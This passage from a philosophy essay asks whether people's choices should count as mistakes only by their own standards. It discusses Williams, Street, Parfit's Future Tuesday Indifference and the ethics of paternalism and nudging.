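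This scrutiny needs rules, and Street can't say that the rules are reasons everyone has, because on her theory all reasons come from people's judgements. She says instead that the rules describe what judging is. Suppose someone says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, knows that only a plane will get her there in time, and sees no reason at all to board one. On Street's account, she hasn't made any judgement about going to Rome, not even a bad one, just as someone without children isn't a parent.

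The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more practical version in 2010. As Herweg and colleagues describe it, researchers should show people the axioms and what their own choices imply. People who then change a choice consider the original irrational, and people who keep it consider it rational, so the same choice can be a mistake for one person and not for another. Researchers in Ohio and Bonn tried to apply this test, but their experiments gave different estimates of how many violations of the axioms are intentional.

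Thaler and Sunstein use the view to set a goal for policy. In *Nudge*, they want governments, employers and cafeteria managers to influence people's choices in ways that leave those people better off "as judged by themselves".

### The case for the view

Owen's family might be right that the army would make him braver. But when they call his refusal a mistake, they suggest that he is failing at something he is trying to do, and he isn't. Judging him by his own standards respects the fact that he is the one who has to live his life. It still allows plenty of criticism. Williams will call people inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, but he objects to the further charge that they are irrational. He calls that charge "bluff" if the critic no longer claims any support from the motives of the person being criticized.

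Williams's argument starts from the premise that a reason must be something a person could act on. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist because of it. He could do so if he came to believe that it was a reason. But his family must claim that he would believe this if he deliberated correctly, not merely if their speeches moved him. If he could reach that belief by deliberating correctly from what he cares about now, he already has a reason of Williams's kind. If he couldn't, Williams sees nothing else the deliberation could start from.

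An opponent can reply that people sometimes just come to see that something matters, without deriving it from anything they cared about before. Williams makes this reply harder to assess because he sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If Owen could come to want to enlist through an inspired leap of imagination, it is unclear whether he has a reason to do so. Williams considers this vagueness a strength of his theory, since he thinks practical reasoning is itself vague, but two people who accept the theory could still disagree about Owen.

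Another advantage of the view is that people can recognise their mistakes. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin will be glad to be told, and an investor who forgot that interest compounds will want to redo the sum. Neither has to adopt a new goal to see what went wrong. Someone whose only fault is not caring about military honour has no such motive to change.

The view also doesn't require values that exist independently of people. *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007) describes human beings as products of natural selection who have to decide what to do and how to feel. Science can explain why such beings ask what they ought to do, but it can't answer the question. Following G. E. Moore, Gibbard notes that two people could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong may have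 made no logical error and misunderstood no concept. If that person has missed some further fact, it is hard to see how creatures like us could detect it.

This supports the own-standards view less than it may seem to, because Gibbard doesn't rely on such facts either, yet he can judge people by standards they reject. He compares a judgement about what one ought to do or feel to a plan. If someone takes a piece of cake I was hoping for, I may decide that they had as much right to it as I did and that my resentment is unwarranted, which is rather like planning not to resent people in such situations. I can also plan to resent cruelty, even in people who see nothing wrong with it. So we can judge others by our own standards without relying on independent values, and the case for judging them by theirs has to rest mainly on respect and on the value of mistakes that people can recognise.

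### When a person's standards conflict

Leonard Savage changed his answer to the Allais problem because it violated an axiom he accepted. Other people have kept their answers and dropped the axiom. All of them were following their own standards, so anyone who wants to judge a person's mistakes by that person's own standards needs to say which standard should govern.

Street answers that the more deeply held judgement takes priority. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, illustrates this with a woman called Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Because her judgement about living is stronger and has more connections to the rest of what she cares about, she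 has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

That is obviously the right answer, but Berker objects that it doesn't follow from what valuing is, because people who act on a shallow value are still valuing something. Street replies that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that Beth should in an important sense be identified with her deepest values. Berker answers that this assumes people's reasons depend on their identity, which is itself a claim about what they ought to do. So Street seems to need at least one standard that doesn't come from the person.

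It is also unclear how to measure depth. Greif imagines a lesbian who hides her sexuality because of her religion, her fear of rejection and her moral disapproval of homosexuality. Suppose being openly gay matters to her with a strength of 6, and each of her three reasons for hiding has a strength of 3. She has most reason to live openly if the strongest value wins, but most reason to keep hiding if the weaker ones are added together, since they total 9. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a theory on which several weaker desires can together outweigh the strongest one, but the idea of valuing doesn't itself require us to add values up in this way. Even if we knew how to add them, depth might be a poor guide. A fear that her parents taught her as a child may be connected to everything else in her life and still be something she would be better off without.

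Sometimes a person holds two conflicting standards equally deeply. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges that they ought to have soup rather than salad for lunch, and also that they ought to have salad rather than soup. They know they can't have both, and they hold both judgements fully and equally weakly. By Street's rules, neither is a real judgement because they conflict so directly, so neither creates a reason. The person may then have no reason to order anything, even though they think they ought to eat and can see that both dishes are nice and filling.

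Street could try adding a rule that people who ought to do something have some reason to take any step that would be enough to achieve it. That would give the person a reason to order the soup, but it would also give every hungry person a reason to commit suicide, since that would end the hunger too. Even if extremely weak, this reason would override most people's firm judgement that they have no reason at all to kill themselves.

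The lunch example depends on assuming that the person doesn't count a dish's being nice as a reason to order it, though most people would. The job-seeker presumably thinks that higher pay counts in favour of a job and a longer commute counts against it, and the circular preferences don't affect either judgement. So the job-seeker can have reasons for taking each job without having a conclusive reason to take any of them. On the own-standards view, the circular preferences are a mistake only if the job-seeker accepts transitivity or would accept it.

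People's standards also change over time, and Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify when people should judge. Suppose one company enrols new employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, and another leaves them out unless they opt in. If most employees come to approve of whichever arrangement they are used to, both companies can claim success, and their employees' judgements give neither company a reason to change.

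Greif gives the more troubling example of a man who used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. Suppose he wasn't misinformed when he was a member, and nothing else he cared about counted decisively against joining. On Street's theory, he had no conclusive reason not to join, so he seems wrong to regret it. Street could reply that most real racists have some facts wrong and care at least somewhat about fairness or kindness. She could also say that his regret expresses his present values and isn't a claim about the reasons he had at the time. But people who regret what they have done usually think they shouldn't have done it, not just that they wouldn't do it now.

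### Dropping the standard

If a mistake is a conflict between a choice and a standard, a person can remove the conflict by giving up the standard. Greif describes Alex, a smoker who values his long-term health and has plans for his seventies that depend on it. Street thinks someone like Alex may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. But suppose Alex considers all this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. He may still be underestimating the value of his health, or he may now value it less. Greif argues Street has no way to tell which is true, so she can't claim that Alex is making a mistake.

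This objection is too quick, because Street judges a value by how it fits with the person's other values. Alex can't stop valuing his health just by announcing that he has. If he still saves money for trips he wants to take when he is 75, worries about his cough and hides his cigarettes from his children, he probably still values his health. If he has cancelled the trips and stopped worrying, he has probably changed his mind. The evidence may be unclear, as evidence of what people care about often is, but there can still be a fact about whether he has changed his mind.

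Also, dropping a standard changes only what counts as a mistake from then on. If Alex valued his health more than smoking on Monday and smoked anyway, he made a mistake by the standards he held that day, even if he drops them on Tuesday.

Gilboa's test is more vulnerable to this problem because it relies on what people do after a short explanation. Someone might keep a choice because they have thought of a good reason for it, or because they don't want to admit they were wrong. The result also depends on which explanation people are given, since Savage's argument and Allais's each won over many readers in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. The test would be more convincing if people heard the best arguments on both sides and gave the same answer months later.

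Greif also objects that people can drop a standard by mistake. Suppose a woman wrongly concludes that staying close to her sister is incompatible with her career, so she stops caring about her sister. Her reasons now depend on the values she has left, so she may no longer have any reason to call her sister. Greif thinks it is hard to take such reasons seriously if an error can create or destroy them.

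But something similar is true on almost any theory. A man who chose the wrong degree may now have good reason to finish it, because he has done most of the work and has come to like the subject. We can say that choosing it was a mistake, even though finishing it isn't. The sister's case is worse because the woman can no longer see what she has lost. On a strict own-standards view, once she has stopped caring, nobody can tell her that she should care again. A defender could count standards she would accept if someone pointed out her original error. That would make her sister relevant again, but the view would once more rely on an idealised version of the woman, and it is hard to say how that version would react.

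### Could people be wrong systematically?

People may share a mistaken way of thinking so widely that their standards include it. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never show ordinary people to be irrational in this way. He thought that the rules of good reasoning come from people's intuitions about particular arguments, once these are organised into a consistent system. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason must rely on the same intuitions, much as a linguist relies on native speakers to work out a language's rules. He concluded that the ability and the rules must match. When people give wrong answers in experiments, they may have been careless, fallen for a kind of illusion or lacked some mathematical training, but on his view their basic way of reasoning can't be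 at fault.

If Cohen was right, the own-standards view would be of little use in judging systematic errors. For example, some people think that tails is more likely after a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett suggested in 1980 that some people might go on accepting this even after reflection. On Cohen's approach, it would be hard to call these people wrong if enough of them agreed.

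Edward Stein replied in *Without Good Reason* (1996) that the rules of good reasoning don't have to match people's actual abilities, even if both depend on intuitions. When we decide how people ought to reason, we can also consider philosophical arguments, probability theory and what psychologists have discovered about our weaknesses. These may lead us to reject a pattern of reasoning that comes naturally to everyone. The comparison with language fails here because people can all be bad at estimating probabilities, even though native speakers can't all be wrong about the grammar of their own dialect.

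The own-standards view can accept most of this, because people have general standards as well as intuitions about cases. Most people who expect tails after five heads also believe that a coin has no memory. If so, five heads followed by tails and six heads in a row each have a probability of 1/64, so heads and tails are equally likely on the sixth toss. Their intuition therefore conflicts with a principle they already hold. Similarly, nearly all the philosophers whose moral judgements depended on the order of the cases would presumably agree that the order shouldn't matter, so a whole profession can make the same mistake by its own standards.

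Someone might still reject the principle and insist that coins do have a memory. If, after a run of heads, he pays 60 for a ticket that pays 100 on tails, he will lose 10 on average. Assuming he wants to make money, he is making a mistake by his own standards, because he has a false belief about how to make it. This answer relies on the behaviour of coins being independent of his standards. Greif points out that Street applies her theory to reasons for belief as well, so what counts as evidence about coins may also depend on the person's standpoint. It seems better to apply the own-standards view only to what people value and to judge their beliefs by the evidence. But that means accepting that at least some standards apply to everyone.

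### Coherent people with terrible or pointless values

Correcting factual errors won't help with someone whose values are consistent, well informed and appalling. In 1999 Gibbard used the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, based on the Roman emperor, who wants to make other people suffer as much as possible. He isn't misinformed, and none of his other values conflict with this one. Greif argues that, on Street's theory, this Caligula has most reason to torture people and his conduct would therefore be right.

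Williams would resist the last step. He writes that "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality", and he could say the same about Caligula, whose trouble is cruelty. According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), Street also wants to distinguish moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. On that distinction, Caligula can be acting wrongly even if he has no reason to stop.

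How convincing this is depends on what it means for an act to be wrong. Gibbard suggests that to think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt from the person who did it. Caligula's victims have grounds for resentment. But if Caligula ought to feel guilty, then he ought to feel something that his own standards give him no reason to feel. A defender of the own-standards view can drop the claim about guilt and still explain why we should fear him, condemn him and lock him up. Many people will feel that this leaves out something important, because they think Caligula fails to see how much suffering matters.

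Street generally asks critics to imagine such people in detail. One example is a perfectly coherent anorexic who values a trim figure above everything else, including her life, knows all the facts, and has no deeper values that make this seem stupid. Street thinks that after long conversations with this woman we might finally say "Go for it". This advice applies only to the imaginary woman. Real people with anorexia often have plans, friendships and fears that conflict with starving, so by the same theory most of them have strong reasons to eat.

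Derek Parfit (1995) gives a stranger example, a man who cares equally about all of his future, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on the Monday before or the Wednesday after. Most people think this is plainly irrational, although it is hard to find any inconsistency in his preferences.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, distinguishes several ways of understanding the man. On one, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he desperately wants to cancel the agony he arranged on Monday. Then it is almost as if a different person takes over his body every Tuesday, and we may object that his self on the other days is mistreating that person.

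Street prefers to imagine a man, Indy, whose attitude stays the same on Tuesdays. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he feels detached from it, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. His choices now seem quite sensible, because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays. But Chappell notes that if we locked Indy in a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Indy therefore cares about how much he suffers, not which day it is, so he isn't the man Parfit described.

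To isolate the preference about Tuesdays, Chappell offers Indy a choice. One option is intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will believe is a Wednesday, so he won't feel detached. The other is moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems so reasonable.

Chappell's test shows that Street's defence makes the example too easy, but it doesn't show that the man is making a mistake by his own standards. If he chooses the intense suffering, he knows exactly how it will feel. His indifference doesn't rest on a false belief or on any other desire, and Tubert points out that we can't rationally criticise such basic desires in the way we criticise a wish to catch the wrong bus. So a consistent defender of the own-standards view has to say he isn't making a mistake.

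This conclusion is harder to accept than the one about Caligula, whom we can condemn for what he does to other people even if he isn't irrational. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays hurts only himself, so if his choice isn't a mistake, there seems to be nothing to criticise.

Defenders can say that our intuitions about such a person are unreliable, because nobody has ever met one. But Street herself accepts that a theory of value must handle imaginary cases. Parfit also compares the man's indifference to the common attitude of people who sometimes put off an ordeal, such as a dental operation, knowing that waiting will make it worse. Parfit thinks the delay gives them no reason to postpone it, since the pain will be no less bad for coming later and will still be theirs. If someone who has thought about this still prefers more pain later to less pain now, the own-standards view again implies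 that they are making no mistake.

### Standards that apply to everyone

Parfit argues instead that some desires are irrational whatever else a person wants. He contrasts this with theories on which people have most reason to do whatever they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. On such theories, someone who calmly preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger would be rational to destroy the world if he had a machine that could do it. A defender might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly could have this preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational and hidden that decision in the phrase "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about people, it is hard to know whether it is true.

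Parfit suggests that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. An example is someone wanting to be in great pain at some future time, knowing that he will hate it and get nothing out of it. Parfit thinks circular preferences are irrational too, even if each one is fine by itself. He leaves open whether everyone must care about morality or other people's needs.

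This view gives the expected verdict about Tuesdays, but its supporters have to show which standards apply to everyone. The Wingraves also think a reason applies to Owen whether he cares about it or not. Williams points out that anyone who believes in such reasons will probably want to say that the Wingraves are wrong, even though the family uses the same words as someone who says that Owen has a reason to avoid agony. Confidence can't be the difference between the two claims. The difference might be that almost everyone who has felt agony wants it to stop, while few people outside military families care about having soldiers for ancestors. But agreement is only evidence of a universal standard, and people have agreed about plenty of things that now seem foolish.

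Street argues that if values were independent of us, countless coherent people could have values quite different from ours and be just as sure they were right. Insisting that we had found the truth would then be like insisting, without checking, that we had won the New York lottery. The comparison assumes that every coherent set of values is about equally likely to be correct. Someone who thinks it obvious that agony is bad will reject that assumption, but to do so they have to rely on the judgement that Street asks them to defend.

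Followers of Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, try to avoid the problem by deriving universal standards from what it takes to have reasons at all, so that each person could find these standards in their own commitments. If they are right, there can't be a coherent Caligula, because everyone who makes judgements about reasons is already committed to caring about other people. Walden contrasts this with Street's view that people's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, so that someone could coherently have no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays or to relieve other people's suffering. Kantians still have to explain exactly where Caligula contradicts himself, and their critics don't think they have.

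The own-standards view isn't entirely free of universal standards either. Berker shows this by looking at judgements about other people. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way to get there is by plane. By Anna's standards, Ben has a reason to take the plane. It doesn't follow that he really has one, because Anna could be wrong about Rome. If Anna thinks that she herself must get to Rome, then by her standards she has a reason to take the plane, but concluding that she really has one requires the further assumption that what people have reason to do depends on their own standards. Defenders of the own-standards view apply this assumption to everyone, including people who would reject it.

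So both sides need at least one claim about what people ought to do that doesn't come from the person they are judging. The own-standards view needs fewer such claims, which is an advantage when nobody can show which others are true. Adding a modest claim, such as that everyone has a reason to avoid pointless agony, would handle the Tuesday case without implying that Owen should enlist or that Joe should eat fruit. It would not resolve the job-seeker's case, since hardly anyone thinks that one rate of exchange between pay and time on a train is right for everyone.

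### Who may correct a mistake

Calling something a mistake is different from being entitled to correct it. The examples so far include all four combinations:

| | Good case for stepping in | Poor case for stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistake by the person's standards** | Taking the petrol away from the gin drinker | Forcing Alex to stop smoking |
| **No mistake by the person's standards** | Stopping Caligula | Making Owen join the army |

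The harm to Caligula's victims justifies stepping in, so we don't need to show that he is irrational. With the gin drinker, there is no time to explain, the danger is serious, and we can be almost certain that he would thank us. Alex has time to think, knows the risks, and may reasonably want to make the decision himself even if he makes it badly. Many mistakes are also too small to be worth correcting. If someone loses a few pennies by breaking the independence axiom, the time spent teaching them decision theory could easily be worth more to them than the money they would save.

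Thaler and Sunstein leave people free to ignore their nudges, so they need less justification than someone who uses force. But the standard "as judged by themselves" only describes what a successful nudge would achieve. It doesn't explain why an employer or a government should do the nudging, especially one with interests of its own.

Judging people's mistakes by their own standards can make interference look more acceptable than it is. A doctor who overrules a patient in the name of health is openly imposing a value, but one who claims that the patient really wants the treatment appears to be serving the patient's own wishes. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers could ignore what people actually wanted and oppress them in the name of their "real" selves.

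Williams discusses a similar patient, who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively says that he has no interest in staying healthy. People who insist that he has a reason to take it may think that at some level he must want to be well. Williams accepts that they often mean this, and that we can seldom be sure a person has no such wish. But it is equally hard to be sure that the patient has one, and a doctor needs more than a guess about the patient's wishes to justify giving him the medicine against his will.
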